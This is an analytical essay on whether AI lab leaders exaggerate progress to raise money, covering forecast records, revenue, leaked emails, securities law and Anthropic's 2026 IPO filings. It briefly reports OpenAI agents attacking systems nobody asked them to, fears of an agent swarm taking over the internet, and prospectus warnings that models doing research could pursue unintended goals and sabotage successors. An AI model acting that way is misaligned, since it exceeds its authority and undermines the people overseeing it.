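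Anthropic has forecast powerful AI that will match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually "across most disciplines", use every interface that a person doing digital work uses, reason on its own about complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and be able to interact with the physical world. A commenter on Taylor's list pointed out that this is less ambitious than it seems, because Nobel-winning discoveries take years and the forecast mentions only weeks. Models already work alone on long software tasks, so the part about reasoning seems fairly likely to come true. Matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines is much more doubtful while models can't design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. The forecast has a few months left, and if Anthropic releases a good model in February, it could argue that the forecast was met.

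Demis Hassabis set a harder test than any of these. He said in 2025 that a benchmark for artificial general intelligence would be a system that could come up with a new Riemann hypothesis rather than prove an existing one, and he put this about three to five years away. The proof of the existing hypothesis doesn't meet that condition, so his forecast stays open until at least 2028.

### What do the scorecards add?

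A handful of famous forecasts could easily give the wrong impression, since people remember the ones that failed. Taylor has collected and graded forecasts each year since *2023 in AI predictions*, and judged that eight of the eleven about 2025 overestimated how fast AI would advance. Of the other three, one was partly right, Marcus correctly predicted that AI would fail most of a list of hard tasks, and Taylor's own forecast underestimated language models.

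Taylor warns that a selection effect will make a list of notable forecasts look too optimistic, even if informed opinion as a whole was about right. People who expect AI to be impressive very soon are more likely to make a notable forecast about next year than people who expect nothing special.

Lab heads made only two of those eight overestimates. Researchers and commentators made the other six, including one who expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. If people with far less to gain made the same kind of mistake, a missed deadline by Amodei or Musk is weak evidence that either was trying to impress investors.

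Keenable's record lists 44 missed forecasts that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025. Six are Musk's, including a million robotaxis by 2020 and a coast-to-coast autonomous drive in 2017. Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg have two each. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic: one about chess in the 1960s, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks's forecast that the deep-learning era would end by 2020.

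This list can't rank the leaders by honesty, because Keenable includes only misses. Someone who made a hundred forecasts and got six wrong would look worse than someone who made two and got both wrong. For the same reason, the list can't show what share of Musk's forecasts came true. A forecast that something won't happen for ten years can be listed as too cautious only after someone notices that it happened early.

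Ajeya Cotra avoided most of these problems by answering a fixed set of questions in advance. In December 2024 Cotra registered forecasts for the end of 2025 in a public survey, then scored them in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. One forecaster is a tiny sample, but the method is better than collecting striking quotations. The results also suggest that the labs' most accurate claims may be about revenue.

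### Did the revenue arrive?

Labs give investors revenue projections as well as promises about intelligence, and these are easier to check. They have mostly been too low.

| Lab and year | Projection | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $12 billion | About $13 billion, according to press reports |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $18 billion | $33.2 billion in the first nine months |

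OpenAI slightly beat its 2025 revenue projection, which is inferred from Fortune's calculation that investors in October 2024 valued the company at about 13 times its expected 2025 revenue. Anthropic had beaten its forecast by 84% with three months of the year left. In February 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's most optimistic revenue projection for 2027 was $34.5 billion. The company almost reached that figure in the first nine months of 2026.

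Growth has slowed since. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which he calls poor by the company's standards. He says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others that quarter.

Anthropic's 2023 fundraising deck appears to have been wrong to predict that the leading labs of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's capability index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Even that small lead is uncertain, because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's model with public settings. Investors who bought because of the predicted lead still got their money's worth, because the market turned out to be large enough for several labs.

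### Who was wrong, and about what?

Musk has the worst record on dated forecasts of the three chief executives. He has missed most often, and his claims were the most sweeping. Amodei's forecasts have tended to be specific and right about the direction, but with dates that were too early. Altman hedges more, so less of what he says can be checked. These are impressions from a few cases each, and choosing two or three interviews differently could change the order of Amodei and Altman.

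Whether a claim ran ahead of what was delivered depended more on the type of claim than on who made it. AI reached hard mathematical results earlier than OpenAI had forecast, and revenue arrived earlier than the labs had told their investors to expect. Predictions that AI would match people at everything, or change how most companies work, were too early. An ordinary explanation is that training works best where a computer can check the answer, and that companies need time to decide what to do with a capable model after they buy it.

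Money could explain part of the pattern as well. A lab that misses a revenue target it gave investors has a problem within a year, so it has good reason to choose a number it can beat. A chief executive who says in an interview that AI will soon surpass everyone faces no such check, and may win over recruits and customers. The theory of strategic exaggeration predicts roughly this combination of caution in private and boldness in public. But this isn't a clean test of the theory, because the private claims were about sales and the public ones about intelligence. A leader could sincerely underestimate sales and overestimate AI's intelligence, as Cotra did.

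### Is being late the same as being wrong?

A forecast that comes true late can still harm people who have to act on it before the deadline. A company that stopped hiring programmers in March 2025 because it expected AI to write 90% of its code by September would have been short of programmers. A lab that signs contracts for chips based on a forecast has to pay on the agreed date, whether or not it has the customers it expected.

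For an investor who can wait, a delay costs much less. At the 15% discount rate that Peterson used for OpenAI, a profit that arrives one year late is worth 13% less today, and a five-year delay would roughly halve its value. An investor who believed Amodei's forecast about code in March 2025 and bought Anthropic shares at that month's valuation of $61.5 billion made a very large profit, even though Amodei was wrong about September.

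Another case on Taylor's list is Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. It didn't happen, but AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, less than 11 months after the deadline. Taylor was right to mark the forecast false, though McLau was closer to the truth than anyone who had dismissed the idea as absurd.

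This defence has a limit. Keenable insists that a later arrival doesn't make the original deadline correct, and without that rule no forecast of progress could ever fail. It also helps to compare the delay with the time the forecaster allowed. A forecast for 2035 that came true in 2036 would be a year late, but few people would mind. Amodei's forecast about code was also a year late, if we take Anthropic's figure for September 2026 as the arrival date. But he had allowed six months at most, and it took eighteen, three times as long.

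How badly a forecast misses depends partly on how far ahead it was made. Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years, and in 2024 that it would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. If both forecasts came true at the end of 2027, the first would have taken about seven years instead of five, which is respectable for a guess made before ChatGPT existed. The second would have taken about twice as long as he said, even though both pointed to 2025.

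## Do the claims change when the incentive changes?

If leaders say that scaling continues because they need money, leaders with different incentives should say something different. Google pays for most of its AI research from its own profits, while several founders have raised large sums by arguing that scaling isn't enough. Some leaders have also made statements that seem bad for their own companies, and lawsuits and leaks have revealed some of what they say in private.

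### What Google's leaders say

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in the spring of 2024 that investors' money had brought "a whole attendant bunch of hype, and maybe some grifting" to his field (quoted in Sloan, 2024, *Is AI the new crypto?*). Over the next two years, he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, often sounded more cautious than Altman and Amodei did in the same months.

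| Period | Google | OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | Pichai: the hill is steeper | Altman: "there is no wall" |
| January 2025 | Hassabis: AGI is probably three to five years away | Amodei: powerful AI is two to three years away |
| August–September 2025 | Hassabis: it's nonsense to call today's models "PhD intelligences" | Altman: GPT-5 is like talking to a PhD-level expert |
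| January 2026 | Hassabis: a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | Amodei: his forecast for 2026 or 2027 won't be far off |

We would expect this if fundraising encourages boldness. But these remarks are all well known, and a start-up leader's remark usually becomes well known because it is bold. Hassabis's Riemann hypothesis test is also harder to meet than Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which explains some of the extra years in Hassabis's forecasts.

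Hassabis, too, argues for continued scaling. In December 2025 he told an Axios conference that labs must push the scaling of current systems "to the maximum", because it would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. So a lab leader with no funding round to close still thought that scaling deserved enormous spending and that AGI would probably arrive within about ten years. Fundraising can't explain his belief in scaling, though it might explain why Amodei's dates are a few years earlier.

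Google's leaders have incentives too. Pichai has to persuade shareholders to let him spend profits on data centres instead of returning the money to them. He told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Hassabis needs a share of that spending for his lab, and he recruits from the same small group of researchers as other labs.

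Their caution may also be self-interested. If investors became nervous about AI start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to pay for compute, while Google could keep paying for it from its advertising profits. Hassabis told the Financial Times in January 2026 that parts of the industry looked like a bubble. He gave the example of start-ups that raise billions before they have a product, a description that didn't fit Google.

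But Google would lose from a general panic too. Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that no company, including Google, would be immune if the bubble burst. Google also owns almost 14% of Anthropic, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), a stake worth roughly $200 billion at the IPO valuation. The stake was worth far less in 2024, so self-interest explains Hassabis's early complaints better than it explains what he says now.

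Fundraising alone doesn't explain what Meta's leaders said. Mark Zuckerberg didn't need a funding round when he wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". But he was offering researchers some of the largest pay packages in history, so hiring may have been reason enough to say it. Yann LeCun, who was still at Meta, was arguing that language models would not lead to superintelligence. Both men worked for the same company and relied on the same profits, so their different claims probably reflected different beliefs.

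### Raising money by saying that scaling isn't enough

LeCun soon found investors for his view, and so did others. The figures below come from company announcements and press reports.

| Company and founder | Money | Valuation | What the founder thinks is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 | $5 billion, then $32 billion | A better idea of what to scale |
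| Periodic Labs (Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk) | $300 million in September 2025 | Not announced | New data from physical experiments |
| Unconventional AI (Naveen Rao) | $475 million in December 2025 | $4.5 billion | Computers that need far less energy |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | About $1 billion sought in early 2026 | About $4 billion before the new money | Learning from experience instead of human text |
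| Advanced Machine Intelligence (Yann LeCun) | $1.03 billion in March 2026 | $3.5 billion before the new money | Models that understand the physical world |

Sutskever described his pitch to Reuters when he announced his company's first $1 billion in funding. He complained that everyone talked about the scaling hypothesis but forgot to ask "what are we scaling?" He said other labs could work long hours and go down the same path faster, while his company would do something different. Seven months later, investors valued the company at more than six times its earlier valuation, though it had no product or revenue. In November 2025 he told Patel that making models a hundred times larger would change things but wouldn't transform everything, and that a system able to learn as well as a person might take five to twenty years.

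Most of these founders say AI lacks what their own company has. A start-up with $1 billion can't outspend OpenAI, so its founder has to tell investors that something besides spending will decide who wins. OpenAI, by contrast, pitched its compute. Investors will back either pitch if it suits the company making it, and some have backed both. Nvidia and Alphabet own shares in Anthropic and also backed Safe Superintelligence, according to Reuters.

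Lab leaders have an incentive to say that their own approach will work, which isn't always the same as saying that scaling continues. A researcher who lost faith in scaling could leave a large lab, express those doubts publicly and still become very rich. That makes it harder to argue that the whole field says scaling continues because nobody can afford to deny it.

Even so, the claim that scaling continues has brought in much more money. The five companies in the table raised about $5.8 billion in total, assuming Silver's company got the $1 billion it wanted. OpenAI raised 21 times as much in its March 2026 round alone. This doesn't prove that investors find the sceptics less convincing, because testing a new idea costs less than a giant training run, so its founder can ask for less. But people who already run frontier labs can't easily change their position, so Altman and Amodei do have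 an incentive to keep saying that scaling continues. If Altman announced that compute no longer mattered much, he would be telling investors that OpenAI had signed hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of bad contracts.

The founders differ in whether their public views changed when they changed jobs. LeCun said much the same at Meta, where his view was awkward for an employer promoting its own language models, so his is the clearest case of a belief that came before the financial incentive. Silver made his argument in a 2025 essay with the computer scientist Richard Sutton while he still worked at Google DeepMind. Sutskever championed scaling at OpenAI and became publicly doubtful only after he left. He may have been responding to evidence, since Orion's disappointing results came out at about that time. But he also started a company that needed scaling to be insufficient, and his public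 statements aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Admissions by Altman and Musk

Leaders seem more believable when they say something damaging, but the admission is good evidence of candour only if they lost something by making it. They lose very little by admitting what everyone is about to find out anyway.

Altman gave up little when he asked his followers in January 2025 to cut their expectations "100x", because no product could have met those expectations. OpenAI's own staff had helped to start the rumours with teasing posts. Nolan reports that the writer Gwern Branwen then suggested OpenAI might have passed the point at which its models could improve themselves. Altman replied that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the following month, "nor have we built it". Any customer would have discovered this within weeks. He promised some "cool stuff" in the same post, and he didn't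 withdraw the claim that mattered to investors, which he had made earlier that month, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

Altman's remarks about over-investment later that year look bolder. At a dinner in August 2025, he told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that somebody would lose a phenomenal amount of money. He also said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. In late September, when asked about a bubble during a tour of one of those data centres in Texas, he said, "People will overinvest and lose money, and underinvest and lose a lot of revenue" (O'Brien, 2025, *Sam Altman on AI bubble*).

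Altman added that "we'll make some dumb capital allocations", but said he was confident of unprecedented economic growth in the long run. About a week later, the press reported the OpenAI staff share sale at a valuation of $500 billion. The buyers included T. Rowe Price, a cautious fund manager by this industry's standards, and the less cautious SoftBank. Talks at that price had been reported since August, so his warnings evidently didn't lower it. He never said that OpenAI was overvalued, and an investor who hears that most AI companies will fail may prefer to buy shares in the biggest one. He deserves a little credit for not denying that there was a bubble.

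Elon Musk has twice admitted that his rival Anthropic had better models. In September 2025 he wrote that winning had never been a possible outcome for Anthropic. He took this back the following July, saying that he had been "clearly wrong" and that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable (Zimmermann, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026). In November 2026 he said that his own forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026).

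By then Musk's AI lab belonged to a listed company, so shareholders could sell as soon as they read this. He was also praising a very large customer, which he had good reason not to offend. Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX was worth $15 billion a year, and Anthropic could end it at short notice. In the July post, he promised never to cut Anthropic off in a way that would hurt it badly.

Musk also pairs his admissions with forecasts. In September 2026 he rated Grok 4.7 about level with Opus 5.0 and said it still needed work on images and other media. *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports his prediction that Grok 4.8 would be clearly better, Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Grok 5 might beat everything. Asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI, he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI. In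 November he again said that Grok 5 could overtake Anthropic within months.

Musk is candid about models that people can test now or very soon, and optimistic about Grok 5, which nobody can test yet. That makes sense if he wants people to believe his claims about Grok 5, but an honest optimist would talk the same way, and Musk believed in electric cars and reusable rockets enough to put his own money into them. His admissions show that he will admit publicly when competitors have beaten him, which many chief executives won't, but we can learn very little from them about whether he believes his forecasts.

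### Anthropic's call to slow down

Anthropic has gone further than anyone else in suggesting slower development of the technology it sells. In June 2026, days after it filed confidentially for its IPO, it published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown if other developers around the world agreed to it and somebody enforced the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are.

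Amodei (2026) made the full case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

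He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with the essay within hours. Agreeing was easy because the essay didn't commit them to anything.

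Trent takes the cynical view that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" around the companies already there. The argument has some force, because if everyone slows down together, the leading lab keeps its lead and can spend less on the race. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His essay was also very optimistic about scaling, at least in the sense of progress from all sources combined. There would be no need to slow down a technology that had stalled, and an investor who believed the whole essay would have expected Anthropic's next models to be extraordinarily capable.

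*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the best reply to the charge that the warnings are a commercial trick. Alexander points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He adds that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. For example, Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

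Alexander is convincing about where the belief came from, but a sincere belief can still be convenient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down about it, so that those companies will copy it. He means this as a way to improve the industry, and it may work. His account also shows one way the belief is convenient, since a reputation for worrying about AI helps Anthropic hire.

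#### Did it cost Anthropic anything?

If a real slowdown delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by one year, its $1.5 trillion valuation would fall by about $196 billion at a 15% discount rate. The loss would be larger if rivals kept going and took its customers. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the company's success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

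The prospectus appeared six weeks after the September essay. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will let in the evaluators but won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own. So the company proposed a sacrifice it would make only if its competitors did too. A respectable argument for this condition is that a careful lab that stopped alone might only hand the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic had given up very little under the proposal by the time it sold its shares.

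Buyers don't seem to have expected a sacrifice either. In November they paid a price that valued Anthropic 55% higher than its May funding round had, though we can't tell why from the price alone. They may have thought that no slowdown would happen, or that it would apply equally to everyone. They may also have cared more about sales. Inquisitr reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, to $81 billion.

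Anthropic's pitch to investors is better evidence against the "doom marketing" theory. If fear sold shares, the company should have been most frightening in its prospectus. The prospectus does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan calls its list of risks perhaps the wildest ever. But Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely for years, thinks the prospectus plays the danger down a good deal and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. In the video for investors, Amodei talked about "an age of miracles".

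Amodei was just as restrained on television. Nolan reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed AI could kill everyone. So8res (2026) complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei changed the subject and then said only that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res thinks AI could kill everyone, and criticises Anthropic for acting as if it didn't believe its own leaders. Trent and So8res can't both be right about which way the company distorts the truth. The prospectus and the interview fit So8res's account better, since Anthropic seems to soften its warnings when it has a large audience and shares to sell.

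In the November essay, Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants Congress to pass a law that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If he is right, Anthropic is taking a risk by asking for the limit. The risk is fairly small while Congress hasn't passed anything, and the limit would also apply to Anthropic's rivals.

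Anthropic has clearly suffered for its stance in one dispute, over military work. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the fight could drive customers away however it ends.

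That dispute wasn't about scaling, so it isn't evidence for what Amodei says about the pace of progress. It shows that he will sometimes give up money for a principle, which makes it harder to explain everything else he says as a sales pitch. But investors put $30 billion into Anthropic that same month, so the company could afford the loss.

### What private documents show

Private statements are more useful than public ones, which always have an audience. Many private statements came out after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that the company had betrayed its non-profit mission. Both sides published old emails, and the court released more.

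Two early messages show OpenAI's founders choosing public statements for their effect. In November 2015, before the launch, Musk told Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that they should announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI later said that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes".

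The two emails show that a lab's leaders sometimes chose a public message because it would impress donors or recruits, and said so to each other. Neither email is about whether scaling continues.

The claims about compute in the emails match what the same people later said in public. In 2017 Sutskever told Musk that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly", and that a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change, and that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote. Both emails came before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in 2020, and OpenAI's first product to earn substantial revenue came later still.

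These messages involved some salesmanship. Sutskever was writing to OpenAI's main donor. In 2017 the founders were also arguing about whether to set up a for-profit company, and the need for billions of dollars was the best reason to do it. Musk's 2018 email is better evidence, because he had left the board that February and had no OpenAI shares to promote. He was telling OpenAI's leaders that they would fail, which he blamed on a shortage of money for compute.

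Brockman's private notes had no audience. In a 2017 entry, which the court unsealed in January 2026, he considered whether to break with Musk and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He was thinking about his own fortune while he decided what OpenAI should become. He also worried at length in the notes about whether the plan was right, so they support both the people who call him greedy and the people who call him sincere.

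The most damaging document is about Altman's honesty in general. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's board before it dismissed Altman in 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. If they are accurate, investors should trust Altman's word less on any subject. But the accusations concern how Altman treated colleagues, and Sutskever doesn't claim in the memo that Altman privately doubted scaling. Sutskever was also one of the people who removed him.

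Leaked memos date from closer to the period in question. In July 2025 Wired obtained a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about it, but said Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without the money. He was defending an unpopular decision to employees who had joined because of the company's principles. That would have been a strange sacrifice to make if he secretly thought more compute wouldn't help.

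In a November 2025 memo reported by The Information, when Google was about to release a strong new model, Altman warned staff that Google's progress could create "temporary economic headwinds" for OpenAI and that the mood outside the company would be rough for a while. OpenAI was working on a model meant partly to fix problems in its pretraining. Altman wanted most of the research team to stay focused on superintelligence. Earlier that month he had told the public that revenue would grow to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

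In his memo to 1,000 or more people, Altman was more worried about the next few months than he sounded in public, which fits strategic exaggeration, but he was just as confident about where the technology was going. A memo to that many people isn't very private, and he probably expected it to leak. His messages from the autumn of 2024, when the results from Orion came in, would settle the matter, but nobody has published them.

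## What changes when investors can sue over the claim?

Altman's messages from the autumn of 2024 might still come out if an investor sued OpenAI, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. Those records would be the best evidence of whether a leader lied, but shareholders who allege securities fraud in the US usually can't demand them until a judge has decided that the evidence already in their complaint is strong enough for the case to proceed.

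The legal risk of saying that scaling continues also depends on where a leader says it. A company has to be much more careful in a prospectus than its chief executive does on social media. Comparing a lab's prospectus with its chief executive's posts therefore gives some idea of which claims the lab will still make when a mistake could cost it billions.

### Fraud, half-truths and puffery

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers private funding rounds and staff share sales as well as listed shares, so it has always barred the labs from lying to investors.

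An investor who sues has to prove that the statement was materially false or misleading, that the speaker knew this or was reckless, that the investor relied on it, and that it caused a loss. Courts usually presume reliance if the shares are listed, on the theory that the market price reflects the company's public statements, but an investor in a private company normally has to prove reliance.

Vague optimism rarely passes the first of these tests. Courts call it "puffery" and assume that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A judge would probably put "There is no wall" in this category, because it includes no measure, date or product. An investor could argue that it was a half-truth, because Altman presumably knew that Orion had disappointed OpenAI. The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a half-truth can break this part of the rule, though silence alone doesn't. The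 investor would still have to persuade a judge that "wall" meant something definite.

Few people could have brought such a case anyway. Only people who bought or sold shares can sue under this rule, so employees who kept theirs because of the post would have had no claim. OpenAI's October 2024 round had closed before the post. SoftBank bought staff shares afterwards, but at the October price, and it would have had to show that four words influenced a purchase it was already pressing for.

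A dated forecast is easier to call false once the date has passed, but the law doesn't punish people for being wrong about the future. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a statement of opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if it leaves out something about its basis that a reasonable investor would need to know. Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months could have been fraudulent if, say, Anthropic's own estimate had been 40%, but there's no sign of such an estimate. Investors in that month's funding round had also bought a week before he made the forecast and have since made a very large profit, so they would have no loss to recover.

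### The stricter rules for an IPO

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material misstatement or misleading omission in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, even if the mistake was honest. Buyers usually don't have to show that they read the document. They can also sue the directors, the executives who signed it and the banks that sold the shares, though these defendants can avoid liability by proving that they investigated carefully. Parekh counts 22 banks on Anthropic's IPO, and the risk of being sued gave each of them a reason to question bold claims.

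Investors can claim very large sums. Suppose Anthropic's prospectus contained a material falsehood, and the shares had fallen from the IPO price of $83 to $60 when buyers sued. The buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion on the 980 million shares in the main offering. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology shares, had caused part of the drop.

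Section 11 doesn't protect every buyer. The Supreme Court ruled in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that people who sue under it must trace their shares to the registration statement. On Anthropic's first trading day, staff could sell existing shares into the same market, so someone who bought that afternoon may be unable to show whether their shares came from the offering or from staff. The suppliers that bought shares privately alongside the IPO can't use Section 11 either and would have to prove fraud.

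SEC staff read and comment on a prospectus, but the agency doesn't vouch for it. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document and that it would be a crime to say otherwise. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the same notice.

Forecasts are especially risky in an IPO because the safe harbour that Congress created for listed companies in 1995 doesn't cover IPOs, or companies that are still private. The safe harbour protects forward-looking statements from most private lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Judges may still dismiss a claim over an IPO forecast if the prospectus surrounded it with specific warnings, so companies have a good reason to include many of them.

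The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is longer than most. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the whole filing at 335 pages, and Mills puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, so the length alone isn't evidence of unusual candour.

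The law also limits what a company can say outside the prospectus. Before it publicly files, it can't offer the shares to the public, and the SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in them. After filing, the company can pitch the shares in person, but it can make written offers only through the prospectus and a few related documents. It can keep publishing ordinary factual news for its customers, but until it is public, this exemption doesn't cover forecasts. If it breaks the rules, the SEC can delay the IPO, and buyers may be able to return their shares for a refund. When Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 IPO, Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus.

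These limits apply even to true statements, and a company can't defend its remarks as puffery. If Altman posted "there is no wall" again while OpenAI was preparing its IPO, the timing could cause him more legal trouble than the content.

| Rule | "There is no wall", November 2024 | Amodei's forecast about code, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Probably too vague | Specific, but fraudulent only if he didn't believe it or hid what undercut it |
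| Prospectus liability (Section 11) | Didn't apply | Would apply if Anthropic had printed it in its prospectus |
| Safe harbour for forecasts | Not available, as OpenAI was private | Not available then or in the IPO, but available now that Anthropic is listed |
| Limits on publicity before an IPO | Didn't apply | Could have applied if he had said it shortly before the IPO |

Anthropic's most dramatic essays came well before these limits were tightest. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company submitted its draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published *When AI Builds Itself*, its argument for a possible slowdown, three days later. But the draft was confidential, and the public filing was almost five months away. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared 44 days before the public filing. An SEC rule protects most statements made more than 30 days before a filing, as long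 as they don't mention the offering. Nobody has shown that Anthropic timed the essay to qualify for this protection.

### What Anthropic told buyers about scaling

Anthropic's discussion of compute was mainly about the risk of buying the wrong amount. Mills reports that the company admitted it had underestimated its needs in the past, and warned that overestimating them could leave it paying for expensive equipment it barely used. Missing certain obligations could also put it in default on other agreements. The passage covers the risk of misjudging customer demand, but not how much a model improves when a lab spends more on training it.

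Amodei used to be much less restrained. In an interview quoted by Contrary Research, he said he and his colleagues had brought from OpenAI the belief that models keep getting better as they are given more compute, with "almost no end to this". Most of Anthropic's value depends on some version of that belief. If the company had stated it as fact in its prospectus and the claim was materially false, the company would have been liable even if Amodei sincerely believed it.

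The risks that Mills picked out don't include a warning that each increase in compute will bring a smaller improvement. SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026) comes closest to identifying this gap. In it, Jason Bloomberg counted 88 risk factors and found none that explicitly covers diseconomies of scale, where the average cost of each unit of output rises as a company grows. He means the cost of running the business, which is separate from diminishing returns in training. A lab could serve each customer more cheaply every year while paying ten times as much for each new improvement in its models.

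In its amended filing, Anthropic warned of slower revenue growth: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates" (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*). Marcus called the filing candid "to some degree" and said he wouldn't buy the shares.

The warnings about progress itself are mostly that it could go too fast. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If those models pursued goals their developers didn't intend, they could introduce flaws into the training of their successors.

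#### A paragraph that changed twice

The passage about AI speeding up Anthropic's own research became much bolder during the fifteen days after the public filing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions, and *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (IT之家, 2026) describes what the company added in the second.

| Version | Would Anthropic notice a big acceleration? | Has it reached its own threshold? |
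|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify" one until afterwards | No statement that it was close |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in time | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model exceeded it |
| 10 November | Unchanged | It has met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expects |

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities. Meeting it requires AI capabilities to advance as much in one year as they would have in two at the normal rate. Research done by AI, as opposed to more staff or compute, must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy lets the company count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

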